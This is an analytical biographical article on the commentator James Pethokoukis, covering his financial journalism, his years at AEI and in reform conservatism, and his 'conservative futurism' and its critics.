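# James Pethokoukis: from financial journalism to conservative futurism and AI

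## Who is James Pethokoukis, and what did he do as a journalist?

James Pethokoukis is an American economics commentator and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. He also edits AEI's blog, AEIdeas, and writes a newsletter called *Faster, Please!*, according to *James Pethokoukis*, a profile page by The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian environmental research group. He treats AI primarily as an economic question and often returns to productivity growth, the rise in output per hour worked, which is the main source of higher living standards over time. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* (2026), he reported a Federal Reserve paper's finding that AI had so far contributed little or nothing to the recent upturn in American productivity growth, and added that he expects it to contribute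 in future. He also opposes the most restrictive AI proposals. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work, to a dislike of risk and disruption that he finds across the political spectrum.

Pethokoukis came to conservative futurism and AI through business journalism. The fullest account of his early years is a Thomson Reuters press release, *James Pethokoukis Joins Reuters Commentary Team* (2009). He graduated from Northwestern University, near Chicago, in 1989 with a double major in Soviet politics and American history. He then graduated from Medill, Northwestern's journalism school, in 1991, without having trained in economics in either program.

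The press release next lists jobs at *USA Today* and *Investor's Business Daily*, without dates or duties. He presumably held them between 1991 and 1997, when his next job began. Later biographies state only that he "has written for" both papers, which could also mean freelance work. The press release is better evidence that he was employed there, since an employer announcing a new hire has usually seen his CV.

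### U.S. News & World Report

In 1997 he joined *U.S. News & World Report*, then a weekly newsmagazine, and he stayed for about twelve years. In the autumn of 2008 he was assistant managing editor of its Money & Business section and wrote a monthly column, "Capital Commerce", and a blog about money and politics, according to a biography reprinted in *How Elite Opinion is Forged in a Time of Crisis, Bailout Division*, a post at the libertarian magazine Reason. The blog was also called "Capital Commerce", according to *James Pethokoukis*, a guest page at the Californian public radio station KCRW.

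Other sources give him different titles. Talking Biz News' *Pethokoukis leaving US News for Reuters* (2009), a trade report, lists him as managing editor of the section, while Hachette Book Group's *James Pethokoukis*, his publisher's biography, lists him as "business editor". "Assistant managing editor" is the safest choice because it dates from when he held the job. He may have been promoted in his last months, but the reporter could equally have left out the word "assistant". "Business editor" looks like shorthand for the same work.

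Sources also disagree about when he left *U.S. News*. A biography that AEI carried in 2014 gives the year as 2008, which is almost certainly a mistake. Thomson Reuters and Talking Biz News both describe him in April 2009 as a *U.S. News* writer who was just leaving. National Review's *Clip and save this James Pethokoukis item from U.S. News and World Report* also quotes his piece "Why Obama Will 'Own' The Recession", which cites newly released minutes of the Federal Reserve's December meeting and treats 2009 as the current year. He must have written it in January 2009 or very soon after.

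Pethokoukis's blog was quick and jokey, and it relied heavily on economic statistics. In the spring of 2008 the news was full of foreclosures, but output had still grown, though only by 0.6 percent, in the last two quarters, and a common rule of thumb says a recession requires two quarters of contraction. "Dude, where's my recession?" he asked, a line that a magazine colleague repeated with approval in The New York Sun's *The Economy*. His reading was fair given the figures he had, but it was wrong. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later put the start of this one at December 2007.

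In his best-documented posts from these years, on the bank bailout of September 2008, Pethokoukis reversed himself within two days. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, had asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from financial firms. Pethokoukis at first fully supported the plan, writing, "It's time for shock and awe." He backed this up with two estimates of what doing nothing would cost over four years, $15 trillion and $26.8 trillion. According to *Slow Down* in The American Conservative, he also warned of unemployment of 20 to 30 percent and mocked the plan's opponents as "MellonHeads". The name presumably alludes to Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary at the start of the Great Depression, known for wanting to let failing firms fail.

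Then he read a new forecast from Global Insight, an economic forecasting firm. Even in its pessimistic scenario, output fell only 1.5 percent from peak to trough and unemployment peaked below 7.5 percent. Pethokoukis compared this with the mild recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 and decided that spending $700 billion to prevent something similar "seems nutsy". He put the total cost, including borrowing, at $2.5 trillion. He argued that Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, would have to be "more explicit about the risks" if they wanted their plan.

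Reason mocked his reversal and wondered how members of Congress could judge the plan if a professional could change his view so much based on the last thing he had heard. The American Conservative took the milder forecast as proof that the bailout was excessive. Reason's complaint is the stronger one. Pethokoukis used the same test on both days, comparing the cost of the rescue with the output it might save, but he used a different forecast each time. The second forecast did not last either. By the following January, with the bailout already law, he was citing a Congressional Budget Office projection of unemployment above 9 percent, well past Global Insight's bad case. Both of his cost estimates also treated the $700 billion as lost, although the Treasury was proposing to buy assets that it could later sell.

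In November 2008 Pethokoukis also wrote about how Barack Obama's plans for health insurance could affect voting. *Tom Daschle, Elephant Hunter* (2008), a post on the writer Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, quotes his main argument. Pethokoukis held that people who own shares, the "Investor Class", are more conservative than other Americans. He thought a new class of people who relied on the government for health cover would make the country less conservative. As evidence he cited Norman Markowitz, who had written in the Marxist journal *Political Affairs* that British workers became much more likely to vote Labour after Labour governments gave them the National Health Service and other social programmes. Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had found the passage and concluded that blocking Obama's plan was "key to the GOP's survival", and Pethokoukis agreed.

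Within days the conservative writer Ramesh Ponnuru had taken up the argument, as The Dish's *Tom Daschle, Elephant Hunter, Ctd* (2008) records, and added a mechanism missing from the British example. He reasoned that voters would blame a state system's failures on underfunding, and that the parties would then compete to spend more, which liberals would usually win. Free-market alternatives would meanwhile look more radical than before. The argument has not held up well as a prediction about elections. Britain's Conservatives returned to office in 1951, three years after the health service opened, and stayed for thirteen years. Republicans took the House of Representatives in November 2010, eight months after Obama's health law passed.

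### Reuters and Breakingviews

Pethokoukis started at Reuters on 18 May 2009 as a columnist in Washington, covering economic policy, regulation and the economy. Reuters wanted a columnist there because the credit crisis had "tilted the balance of U.S. financial power" from New York towards Washington, as Jonathan Ford, its head of commentary, explained in the Thomson Reuters release. With the bailout, a large bank's survival, and the terms of it, had come to depend on the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and Congress, so a service for people in financial markets needed someone who followed all three. Pethokoukis was an obvious candidate because he was a business editor who had spent the crisis blogging about money and politics.

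Pethokoukis joined a new commentary team that Reuters was building, with about 25 journalists, mainly in London and New York. They would write short opinion columns every day, longer ones when a subject deserved it, and a financial blog under Felix Salmon, already a well-known blogger. Peter Thal Larsen, formerly banking editor of the *Financial Times*, led the European side. Pethokoukis reported to Jeffrey Cane, the American editor, and was to write for both the blog and the longer columns.

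Most later biographies leave this team out and say simply that he was the Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews. That was true only after a merger. Breakingviews was a separate financial commentary service, with Hugo Dixon as its founder and Ford, by then at Reuters, as a co-founder. Thomson Reuters, the agency's parent company, bought it in 2009 for a reported £13 million, according to The Baron's *Breakingviews founder steps aside, new editor appointed* (2012), an article on a news site for Reuters people. Dixon said in 2012 that the company had spent the past three years integrating the two businesses. Pethokoukis's own label had changed early in that process: by March 2010 his Reuters profile described him as the "Money & Politics columnist" for Reuters Breakingviews. (It also recorded that he was a 2002 *Jeopardy!* champion.)

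Pethokoukis kept his blogging habits. In *Should Obama's econ team resign in protest?* (2010), he immediately answered his own headline: "They won't, of course. Kind of extreme." Most of the post is a long quotation from Richard Rahn of Cato, who thought Obama's advisers were lending their names to policies with no basis in economic theory. Rahn cited the example of Paul McCracken, who resigned as Richard Nixon's chief economic adviser when Nixon introduced wage and price controls against his advice. Pethokoukis then added one sentence of his own, labeled "Me:", saying that the team must at least be going crazy over the lack of effort on trade. He had used the same device in the "nutsy" post at *U.S. News*. It makes for a thin argument, since the reader learns that he finds Rahn's case interesting but little about whether he accepts it.

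The subject tags on that blog give a fair idea of his beat in early 2010. They include the budget deficit, the Federal Reserve, the gold price, executive pay, cap-and-trade, the 2012 election and economic growth, but not technology.

Pethokoukis had room to develop an argument in his longer columns. *Obama should be pro-market, not pro-business*, published by Reuters on 21 July 2010, discussed a dispute between the White House and big companies. Jeff Immelt of General Electric had complained that government and business were "out of sync", and Ivan Seidenberg of Verizon that federal intervention was making it harder to raise capital. Pethokoukis accepted much of their case, noting that the American corporate tax rate was the second-highest among advanced economies, that trade agreements were stuck in Congress, and that companies were holding $1.8 trillion in cash that better policy might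 encourage them to use. In a weak recovery, he wrote, "every government policy should be optimized for economic growth".

But he denied that this meant pleasing chief executives. He distinguished pro-market policy, which makes markets fairer and more efficient for everyone and encourages new competitors, from pro-business policy, which often gives public money to favoured firms or makes it harder for others to enter. When the US Chamber of Commerce wanted savings from social insurance, Pethokoukis suggested also cutting the $90 billion a year that, by Cato's estimate, businesses received in subsidies and tax breaks, and using the savings to lower the corporate tax rate for all of them.

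He cited companies that wanted more government. Walmart had lobbied for a rule forcing employers to provide health insurance, knowing that it could bear the cost more easily than smaller retailers. Big banks complained about new regulation, but Congress had neither broken them up nor capped their size, and the largest had grown since the crisis. On climate, large firms had pushed for cap-and-trade, a system of tradable pollution permits whose complexity, he thought, made it an ideal target for lobbyists.

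This column is much better than the bailout posts. Its argument rests on a distinction that readers can test against examples, and no single forecast could overturn it. It is less useful for making decisions, because many measures help both existing firms and newcomers. Pethokoukis conceded this overlap, citing deficit reduction as an example, but he offered no way to sort the harder cases. The column shows that he favored markets without supporting everything large companies asked for. It also states the priority he gives to growth, thirteen years before his book on the subject.

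### CNBC

Pethokoukis also appeared on television during all of these jobs. The biography that Reason reprinted shows that he was an official contributor, or regular outside commentator, at the business news channel CNBC by late September 2008, while his main employer was still *U.S. News*. This was some months before the Reuters announcement mentioned the role. He appeared often on *Power Lunch*, *The Call* and *Kudlow & Company*, whose host, Lawrence Kudlow, had worked on the budget in the Reagan administration. He has also been a guest on CNN, MSNBC, Fox News and Fox Business, and on *Nightly Business Report* on public television.

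He kept the CNBC role while at Reuters and after he left for AEI in 2011. In January 2013, AEI's biography page *James Pethokoukis* still listed him as an official CNBC contributor. AEI's record of his recent work includes an appearance on the channel's *Morning Call* on 22 September 2026 to discuss profits, China and AI's effect on the markets.

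## What has he done at the American Enterprise Institute since 2011?

Pethokoukis announced his departure to his 8,874 Twitter followers in the style of a news agency bulletin: "FLASH: Pethokoukis to leave Reuters by week's end". About an hour later he added that he would become "economics blogger at the American Enterprise Institute". He also joked that Jack Shafer, a media critic whom the online magazine Slate had just laid off, was coming "to take my chair".

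The tweets survive in Martinelli's *Reuters columnist live blogs departure via Twitter* (2018), though the 2018 date must come from a later republication. The journalism institute Poynter (2011) published the Reuters memo on Shafer's hiring on 6 September 2011. Pethokoukis sent his tweets while commenting on the "Buffett Rule", a minimum tax on millionaires that Barack Obama proposed later that month, so he probably left in the second half of September. Shafer was only a loose replacement for Pethokoukis, because Reuters had hired Shafer to write about media and politics, not economics.

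### AEI and its donors

AEI is a think tank that employs people to research public policy and argue about it in public. New York businessmen founded its predecessor in 1938, and free enterprise is still its main cause. Reporters call it conservative, center-right or right-wing. Its 2025 revenue of $75.4 million came from individuals, foundations and corporations, according to AEI's donation page. Annenberg Classroom's *American Enterprise Institute*, a guide on a civics education site, notes that AEI does not disclose its donors. It rates AEI's factual standards as high but finds "a distinctly partisan tilt" in its reports.

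When Pethokoukis moved from Breakingviews to AEI, his audience changed from people in financial markets to policymakers and the general public, and his pay came from donors instead of a news company. He had already argued for his opinions at Reuters, but the move also let him help a political party write its program, which he did in 2014.

AEI takes no institutional positions and promises its scholars academic freedom, according to its self-description in Devex's *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*. In principle, Pethokoukis can therefore publish without anyone else's agreement. The same description commits the institute to "strengthening the free enterprise system", so most of its scholars presumably support free enterprise.

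Critics have questioned how independent AEI is of its donors. In March 2010, eighteen months before Pethokoukis arrived, AEI ended the position of David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush. Frum had just published an article criticizing Republicans for refusing to bargain over Obama's health law, and he came to believe that donors had pressed for his removal. But he also reported that AEI's president, Arthur Brooks, had welcomed the article, blamed "hard times" for the decision and offered to let him stay without pay.

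Foreign money has also raised questions. AEI now says it accepts no money from any government, but The Nation reported that Taiwan's representative office in Washington was among its four largest funders in 2009. Neither case involves Pethokoukis. His most detailed policy proposal from these years would have forced the largest American banks to shrink, which a corporate donor would be unlikely to request.

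### His titles

In January 2013 AEI's biography page listed him as its "Money & Politics columnist-blogger", a title close to his old one at Reuters. By May 2014 he was the DeWitt Wallace Fellow, according to the contributor's note in YG Network's *Room To Grow*, a book of policy essays published that month. AEI still described him as a "columnist and blogger" in October 2014, probably because it had not updated its page.

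He remained the DeWitt Wallace Fellow for about nine years. The Hub, a Canadian commentary site, used that title in March 2023, as did Hachette's biography for his book later that year. By June 2024 he was a senior fellow and held the DeWitt Wallace Chair, according to ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank that had him on its podcast. AEI probably gave him the chair in 2023 or early 2024. These biographies don't explain the name, which presumably honors DeWitt Wallace, who founded *Reader's Digest* with his wife, Lila.

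The promotion does not seem to have changed his work much. The Breakthrough Institute lists the same main duties under his new title as earlier biographies did under his old one.

### The blog, the podcast and the columns

AEI's *22 conservative reforms to help America's middle class* (2014), which AEIdeas filed under his name, is a good example of his blogging. It condenses *Room To Grow* into a numbered list that takes a few minutes to read. Two items come almost word for word from Pethokoukis's own chapter, though he left out his ideas on patents and copyright. The format is useful for spreading proposals but poor for judging them. For instance, one item would exempt the long-term unemployed from payroll tax during their first months in a new job, but the post does not estimate what this would cost or how many people it would help.

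His podcast, *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis*, started in 2012. AEI's Apple Podcasts page for it advertises weekly interviews with economists, business leaders and academics, but LanguaTalk's episode list shows only ten episodes between February and November 2025, each 21 to 32 minutes long. The guests included the economists Edward Glaeser, on housing, and Deirdre McCloskey, on the ideas behind American independence. More than half were AEI colleagues, such as Andrew Biggs on retirement and Derek Scissors on tariffs, so the podcast also publicizes the institute's own work. The latest episode listed is from 11 November 2025, and it is unclear whether he has made any since.

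Pethokoukis also wrote columns for the magazine The Week, from about 2014 to early 2022, judging by the events they discuss. An early one was headlined "Save the American economy. Have a baby. Make it three." He wanted the government to give families financial incentives to have children, who would grow up to be workers, taxpayers and entrepreneurs. His case was about economic growth, rather than the moral or religious reasons many conservatives have for favoring larger families. In another early column, he argued that Washington should worry less about inequality and more about how to create more billionaires.

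He was willing to criticize a Republican president, just as he had criticized big companies at Reuters. His columns for The Week include "Trump's visa ban is economic suicide", in which he predicted catastrophe for American innovation and entrepreneurship, and "Trump didn't fix the economy that Obama didn't break", in which he doubted that Trump had done much to improve the economy.

### Reform conservatism

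Pethokoukis's main political project in his first years at AEI was reform conservatism, a movement to update Republican economic policy while keeping its free-market principles. It took shape after Mitt Romney lost the 2012 presidential election. Pethokoukis explained the loss in The Week's *Conservative reformers haven't been defeated. They're just biding their time*, arguing that talk of heroic entrepreneurs and tax cuts for "job creators" had not persuaded people whose incomes were stagnant. He cited exit polls in which voters said, by a margin of nearly 20 points, that Romney's policies would favor the rich over the middle class.

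The reformers were a small group of writers and policy experts. The journalist Ryan Cooper profiled them in March 2013 as "reformish conservatives", and a year later The New York Times Magazine called them "reformicons", as Cooper recalled in The Week's *2014 doomed the reformocons*. *Room To Grow* was their manifesto. Its publisher, the YG Network, was an advocacy group that supported the "Young Guns" movement of the Republican congressmen Eric Cantor, Kevin McCarthy and Paul Ryan. Cantor, then House majority leader, and Mitch McConnell, the party's Senate leader, joined the reformers at an AEI event that the conservative journalist Continetti called the movement's "debut, however modest", as a political force. Cantor lost his primary election within weeks of the event.

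Most of the book's proposals used government to help people with low and middle incomes, but through tax credits and markets instead of new federal programs. Parents would get a larger child tax credit that also reduced their payroll taxes. Unemployed people could get help moving to a new job instead of continued benefits. Colleges would repay part of any student loan their former students defaulted on, giving them a reason to steer students towards courses that pay off. Tax credits for people without insurance from an employer would replace much of Obama's health law.

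Pethokoukis wrote the chapter on regulation and finance. He began with evidence that Americans were founding fewer companies. New firms made up about half of American businesses in 1982 but only a third by 2011, and the number of young technology firms fell from 113,000 in 2001 to below 80,000. He suggested that a possible cause was "crony capitalism", in which the government protects established companies from competition and failure.

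His main example was the banks. Lenders expect the government to rescue a very large bank, so they charge it less interest than a small one. Pethokoukis cited estimates that this advantage was worth $70 billion to just over $80 billion a year. It helps large banks take business from small ones, which make nearly half of all bank loans to small businesses. As the small banks shrink, new companies could find it harder to borrow.

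He therefore wanted much higher capital requirements, which limit how far a bank can rely on borrowed money. Under a proposal then in Congress, the largest banks could borrow only 85 percent of what they lent, compared with 94 or 95 percent under the rules regulators were preparing. Shareholders would bear more of any loss, and the extra cost would push the largest banks to shrink or break up. Pethokoukis had at first supported the bank bailout in 2008, but he now wanted banks to be able to fail without being bailed out.

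In the rest of the chapter, he applied the same reasoning to other protections. He criticized copyright terms that had grown from 14 years, renewable once, to the author's lifetime plus 70 years. He took up the economist Alex Tabarrok's suggestion that patents should last three, ten or twenty years depending on the industry, with shorter terms for software and longer ones for medicines. He also endorsed "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm.

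The chapter develops the distinction Pethokoukis drew at Reuters in 2010 between helping markets and helping businesses, and adds specific remedies. He showed that new firms were becoming scarcer and that large banks had an unfair advantage, but his causal argument is weak because he did not measure how much the advantage contributed to the scarcity. Young technology companies, whose decline worried him most, usually raise money from venture capitalists rather than banks.

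After Republicans won the Senate in November 2014, Cooper argued that the victory had doomed the reformers because the party no longer thought it needed new ideas. A year later, after a debate in which Donald Trump defended mass deportation and Ted Cruz praised the gold standard, Cooper declared their defeat final. Pethokoukis, who counted himself among the reformers, replied in the *Biding their time* column that Marco Rubio and Jeb Bush had adopted parts of the agenda. He conceded that every Republican candidate would cut taxes for the rich "way, way too much", but he argued that parties change slowly. The Democrats lost three presidential elections in a row before Bill Clinton won, and Britain's Conservatives lost three elections before David Cameron led them back to power.

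These examples support Cooper's argument more than Pethokoukis's. If parties modernize only after repeated defeats, their large victory in 2014 gave Republicans less reason to modernize. Pethokoukis also noted that Rubio was the most likely nominee according to prediction markets, but Trump won the nomination. As Trump rose, the reformers offered a program that included no further tax cuts for people earning more than $250,000. The New Republic mocked it as moderate Democratic policy with better branding.

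In 2016 Pethokoukis described Trump's platform as "a bizarro version of the reformicon agenda". He explained in a 2023 interview with The Hub that both Trump and the reformers had seen that Republicans could not simply repeat the policies of 1980. The reformers still believed in economic freedom and wanted new policies to advance it. Trump, who he thought had never much believed in that principle, offered an inward-looking, "drawbridge-up" conservatism. Pethokoukis attributed Trump's success to the financial crisis, the slow growth that followed, worries about China and an unappealing Democratic nominee.

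This helps explain why voters wanted something different, but it is less useful for explaining why Republicans preferred Trump's version. Hillary Clinton's unpopularity may have helped Trump in November 2016, but he had already beaten Rubio and Bush in the primaries. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist and fellow reformer, gave a more convincing reason in *The Hard Road to Conservative Reform* (2018). He thought the movement had been too lukewarm and technical to compete with Trump's sweeping promises.

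Douthat was reviewing a book in which the policy writer Oren Cass tried to fix that problem. Cass took a much darker view of what globalization had done to American workers. The book divided the reformers. Pethokoukis and his AEI colleague Michael Strain were among its sharp critics, according to the Las Vegas Sun's version of the column.

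## How did an interest in economic growth become "conservative futurism"?

At Reuters and in his reform conservative years, Pethokoukis mostly looked to tax, trade and banking policy for faster growth. Around 2020 he turned to technology. Conservative futurism is his view that conservatives should build the conditions for growth and invention instead of resisting change or planning the future in detail. It grew out of a disappointment that was by then about twenty years old.

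In the 1990s Pethokoukis covered technology stocks for *Investor's Business Daily* in California, then the stock market for *U.S. News*. He told the policy writer Brink Lindsey (2024), in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis*, that he had come to believe the internet had fundamentally changed the American economy. For years he kept a Lehman Brothers forecast from late 1999 that the boom would last another decade, but the boom soon faded. He next hoped that smartphones would raise productivity, but "you really didn't see it in the data". During the 2010s he came to see slow growth as America's normal condition since 1973 and the late 1990s as the exception. He began a book about it in the summer of 2020, with the working title *Lost Future*.

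### The newsletter

Pethokoukis was publishing his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, by April 2021. The first issue, probably from earlier that spring, carried an interview with Ronald D. Moore, the producer of *For All Mankind*, a television series in which the Soviets reach the Moon first and the space race never ends. Pethokoukis mentioned it in his 25 April issue, *Lost Future*, which shares its title with the early draft of the book. He also wrote that "a big reason" for the newsletter was to promote policies that would bring on the next wave of innovation.

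In June 2022, an issue contained an essay, five questions for an expert, a list of short reading recommendations and a quotation (Pethokoukis, 2022, *What we should learn about Elon Musk and SpaceX*). By 2026, Pethokoukis was publishing several times a week. In the last week of July, he sent out an 881-word essay on Wednesday, a podcast on Thursday and a 1,380-word essay on Saturday. On Sunday, *FP! Week In Review #43* (Pethokoukis, 2026) summarized all three and included the week's "Up Wing and Down Wing news". Everyone can read the start of the digest, but the rest is for paying subscribers, apart from occasional free access.

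The newsletter has had its own podcast since 2022, separate from the one he hosts for AEI. Most episodes are free and last about half an hour. Since late 2025 he has published the transcripts in the weekly digest instead of with the free episodes. The podcast reached episode 105 in September 2026 and episode 113 on 20 November.

The newsletter also overlaps with his job at AEI, which republishes issues and podcast episodes on its own site under the *Faster, Please!* label. The site's *Optimism* topic page mixes them with his AEIdeas posts, so readers would struggle to tell which pieces he wrote for the institute and which for his subscribers.

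### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis named his outlook "Up Wing" in March 2022. In *Forget about Left Wing and Right Wing*, he argued that the most important division in American politics is between the Up Wing and the Down Wing. Up Wingers think people can make the future better than the present, and they accept the discomfort that comes with rapid growth and invention. Down Wingers put caution or limits first. They tend to see the economy as zero-sum, so they expect any extra growth to enrich billionaires and damage the environment.

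Both groups include people from the left and the right. His Up Wing examples were the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk, and the center-left journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who wanted government to make housing and clean energy easier to build. He also counted Social Security, the Marshall Plan and the Moon landings as Up Wing achievements, so being Up Wing does not require support for small government.

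In his book, he added that Down Wingers want innovators to show that a technology is safe before they use it, while Up Wingers want opponents to justify stopping it. The Up Wing position is close to the "permissionless innovation" he had endorsed in 2014.

Pethokoukis took the terms from Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, a futurist who published *Up-Wingers* in 1973 and renamed himself FM-2030 because he hoped to live until that year. Esfandiary was a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, but Pethokoukis says he is not one himself. Another forerunner is Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), which Pethokoukis calls "very influential" and which divides people in much the same way.

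The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of the book, but objected in *Which political axis* that a good political axis should describe both sides in terms that each could accept. Pethokoukis writes that Down Wingers accept limits and even yearn for them, but few people who oppose a particular power station would describe themselves that way. The label also groups people who doubt the safety of one technology with people who want the whole economy to shrink.

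People can also be Up Wing about housing and Down Wing about something else. By September 2026 Pethokoukis was complaining that "techno-panic" about AI had gained acceptance in the abundance movement, which includes Klein and Thompson. The labels describe opinions about particular technologies better than they describe people or movements.

### The argument of *The Conservative Futurist*

*The Conservative Futurist* went on sale on 3 October 2023. Pethokoukis wanted it published that year because it was the fiftieth anniversary of the Great Downshift, his name for the slowdown in American productivity growth and technological ambition that he dates to about 1973. He started the book as a lament. By the time he finished the manuscript in January 2023, he had seen SpaceX's progress, the rapid development of Covid vaccines, new gene-editing treatments and the release of ChatGPT, and he thought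 America could still recover the future it had lost.

Pethokoukis begins with the postwar boom. Prominent economists had expected mass unemployment when the soldiers came home. Instead, living standards doubled between 1948 and 1973, according to *Where Did It All Go Wrong?*, a critical review in The American Conservative. The share of households with a television rose from one in ten in 1950 to two-thirds by 1955. By the 1960s, executives, officials and forecasters treated fast growth as permanent. In *Future Shock* (1970), the bestselling writer Alvin Toffler worried that people would not be able to cope with so much growth. Productivity growth then dropped, and its only recovery since lasted about a decade, from the mid-1990s.

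Productivity grew about twice as fast from 1949 to 1973 as it did from 1973 to 2016. In 2021, Pethokoukis cited an estimate by the economists Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers that median pay in 2016 would have been about 41 percent higher, all else equal, if the earlier pace had continued. He also cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that the later slowdown, after the mid-2000s, cost $95,000 of output per worker.

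In the book he makes a bigger claim, that the economy would now be about twice its actual size. The American Conservative's reviewer reports that median household income would have been $140,000 instead of $70,000. James Meigs, a former editor of *Popular Mechanics*, puts that income at $125,000 in his favorable Washington Examiner review, *The optimistic conservative's guide to the future* (2023).

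These figures look high next to the one from 2021. Doubling the economy over fifty years would require growth to be about 1.4 percentage points faster every year. Stansbury and Summers' result implies that this would raise median pay growth by only about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, $70,000 would have become roughly $104,000 after fifty years. Pay and household income are different measures, so the estimates can't be compared exactly, but the loss is large by either measure.

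Pethokoukis thinks some causes of the slowdown in growth were beyond anyone's control. By the 1970s, factories had electrified and the combustion engine was in wide use, so the biggest gains from both had passed. Oil prices quadrupled after 1973. New ideas also became harder to find. One paper he cites estimates that research spending would have to double every 13 years to make up for this.

He blames the rest on American choices, starting with regulation. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. These studies were originally about ten pages long but now usually exceed 500, and permits for infrastructure can take a decade or more. Nuclear power suffered most. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry finished barely half of its 129 approved projects.

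He also thinks the country stopped attempting ambitious projects. Washington cut back the space program after Apollo and never replaced it with another national project. Meanwhile, writers predicted mass starvation, and films such as *Soylent Green* showed the future as a disaster. In his view, people who expect a bad future won't pay for ambitious projects or put up with the disruption they bring.

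His remedies follow from these causes. He would scrap much of the NEPA process, loosen the zoning rules that limit housing in productive cities, double all forms of research and development, and admit more immigrants. To change the culture, he wants more optimistic science fiction and a revival of World's Fairs. He has also proposed a "Genesis Clock", an answer to the Doomsday Clock, that would move closer to dawn as poverty and disease decline.

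Congress has since taken up the NEPA part of this program. In November 2026 the Senate passed a permitting bill that would make major changes to the law, and the bill went back to the House. Pethokoukis (2026) discussed the bill with the law professor James Coleman in *Build, baby, build*.

### How much of the slowdown was self-inflicted?

The remedies depend on why growth slowed. If bad rules and gloomy attitudes held it back, changing them should speed it up a great deal. But the economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the combustion engine and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth century were a rare cluster that nothing since has matched. If he is right, better policy would help much less.

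Pethokoukis's most dramatic evidence in the book for the cost of regulation is a study that estimates the economy would be nearly four times larger if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. That estimate is too large to fit his own account. He puts the loss from the entire Great Downshift at about half of potential output, so regulation alone would explain more than all of it, leaving nothing for oil prices, scarcer ideas or a lack of research to explain. The study also implies that regulation was already holding America back in the 1950s and 1960s, the years he admires.

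The timing also fits this explanation poorly. NEPA was three years old in 1973, and the Three Mile Island accident was six years away. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, although NEPA was still in force and Hollywood was still making films like *The Matrix*. Pethokoukis calls the late 1990s the most Up Wing period that most Americans can remember, but computers and the internet are a simpler explanation for the boom than a change in rules or mood.

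Some of the figures he has cited support the same conclusion. In 2021 he quoted the Congressional Budget Office on total factor productivity, the part of growth that comes from innovation instead of extra labor or equipment. This productivity grew by around 3 percent a year in the 1930s, faster than in the 1920s, even though few Americans were optimistic during the Depression. The budget office credited earlier breakthroughs in electricity, engines, chemicals and telecommunications, much as Gordon would.

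Slowdowns in other countries are also a problem for an explanation based on American policy. Pethokoukis praises France for handling nuclear power better, yet French productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, as it did in most rich countries. American environmental law cannot have caused the French slowdown, although the comparison is imperfect because Europe was also finishing its postwar catch-up with the United States.

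The research argument also needs a qualification, because total American spending on research and development is about 3 percent of output, roughly what it was during the space race, as Robert Bellafiore points out in The New Atlantis' *Accelerating to Where?* (2024). The government's share has fallen, and companies have made up the difference. That could still slow growth, since companies have less reason to pay for basic science that their competitors can use. But saying that Americans now do a different kind of research is a weaker claim than saying they have generally retreated from it.

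Pethokoukis has a reasonable reply to much of this. He told Lindsey that outside forces caused the downshift but that Americans controlled their response. For him the deeper question is "why it was so sustained". This addresses the timing problem, because rules that came too late to start a slowdown could still prolong one. He also admitted that the right had done little about it, since Republican presidential candidates had not campaigned to change NEPA.

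Lindsey doubted that the cultural change was avoidable. He argued that rich people have more to lose and so become more careful, which would make caution a result of growth as well as an obstacle to it. Pethokoukis agreed that some correction was inevitable, but not "this level of an overcorrection for this long". Work by the Yale economist Ray Fair gives him some support. Fair noticed that infrastructure spending began to fall as a share of output just as large budget deficits appeared, and he reads both as signs that Americans had become less patient. This is better evidence than a list of gloomy films because it concerns what the country did with its money, but it cannot show why people changed.

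His case is therefore convincing for nuclear power and construction, where the delays are easy to document. He has not shown that policy and culture account for most of the economy-wide slowdown, and he gives no estimate of their share that is consistent with his other numbers.

### Is it conservative?

Pethokoukis knows the title sounds like a contradiction and has joked that it resembles "military intelligence". His defense starts with Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman many conservatives regard as their founder. Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Pethokoukis concludes that conservatives have a duty to the future as well as the past. He wants to conserve a liberal inheritance of individual rights, personal freedom and markets, and he wants each generation to build on it and pass it down.

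His model of a futurist is Herman Kahn, a Cold War theorist of nuclear strategy who partly inspired the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the 1970s Kahn began forecasting abundance, and in *The Next 200 Years* (1976) he expected people to master the solar system. Pethokoukis admires Kahn's method more than his predictions. He told The Hub that Kahn thought a society that laid the foundation for growth and made a few good decisions would probably be all right. So Pethokoukis offers no forecast for 2089 and rejects the idea of a government department that plans the future. In his view, people would shape it through their own decisions.

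Bellafiore liked many of the proposals but thought the book's definition of conservatism would suit voters for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton as well as voters for George W. Bush. He also found passages that treat looking to the past for wisdom as a habit humanity was right to drop. This is a fair criticism of the appeal to Burke, who saw society as a partnership that includes the dead. Pethokoukis writes a lot about what we owe our descendants but takes little from our ancestors apart from free institutions.

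Bellafiore's larger complaint is that Pethokoukis hopes growth will make political conflict less important. People disagree about artificial wombs, surveillance and online pornography because they want different things, and a richer country would still have to choose between them. Pethokoukis did tell Lindsey that Americans worried less about inequality in the booming 1990s, when most people's lives were improving. That is a good answer to disputes over money, but it doesn't address disagreements about what technology is for.

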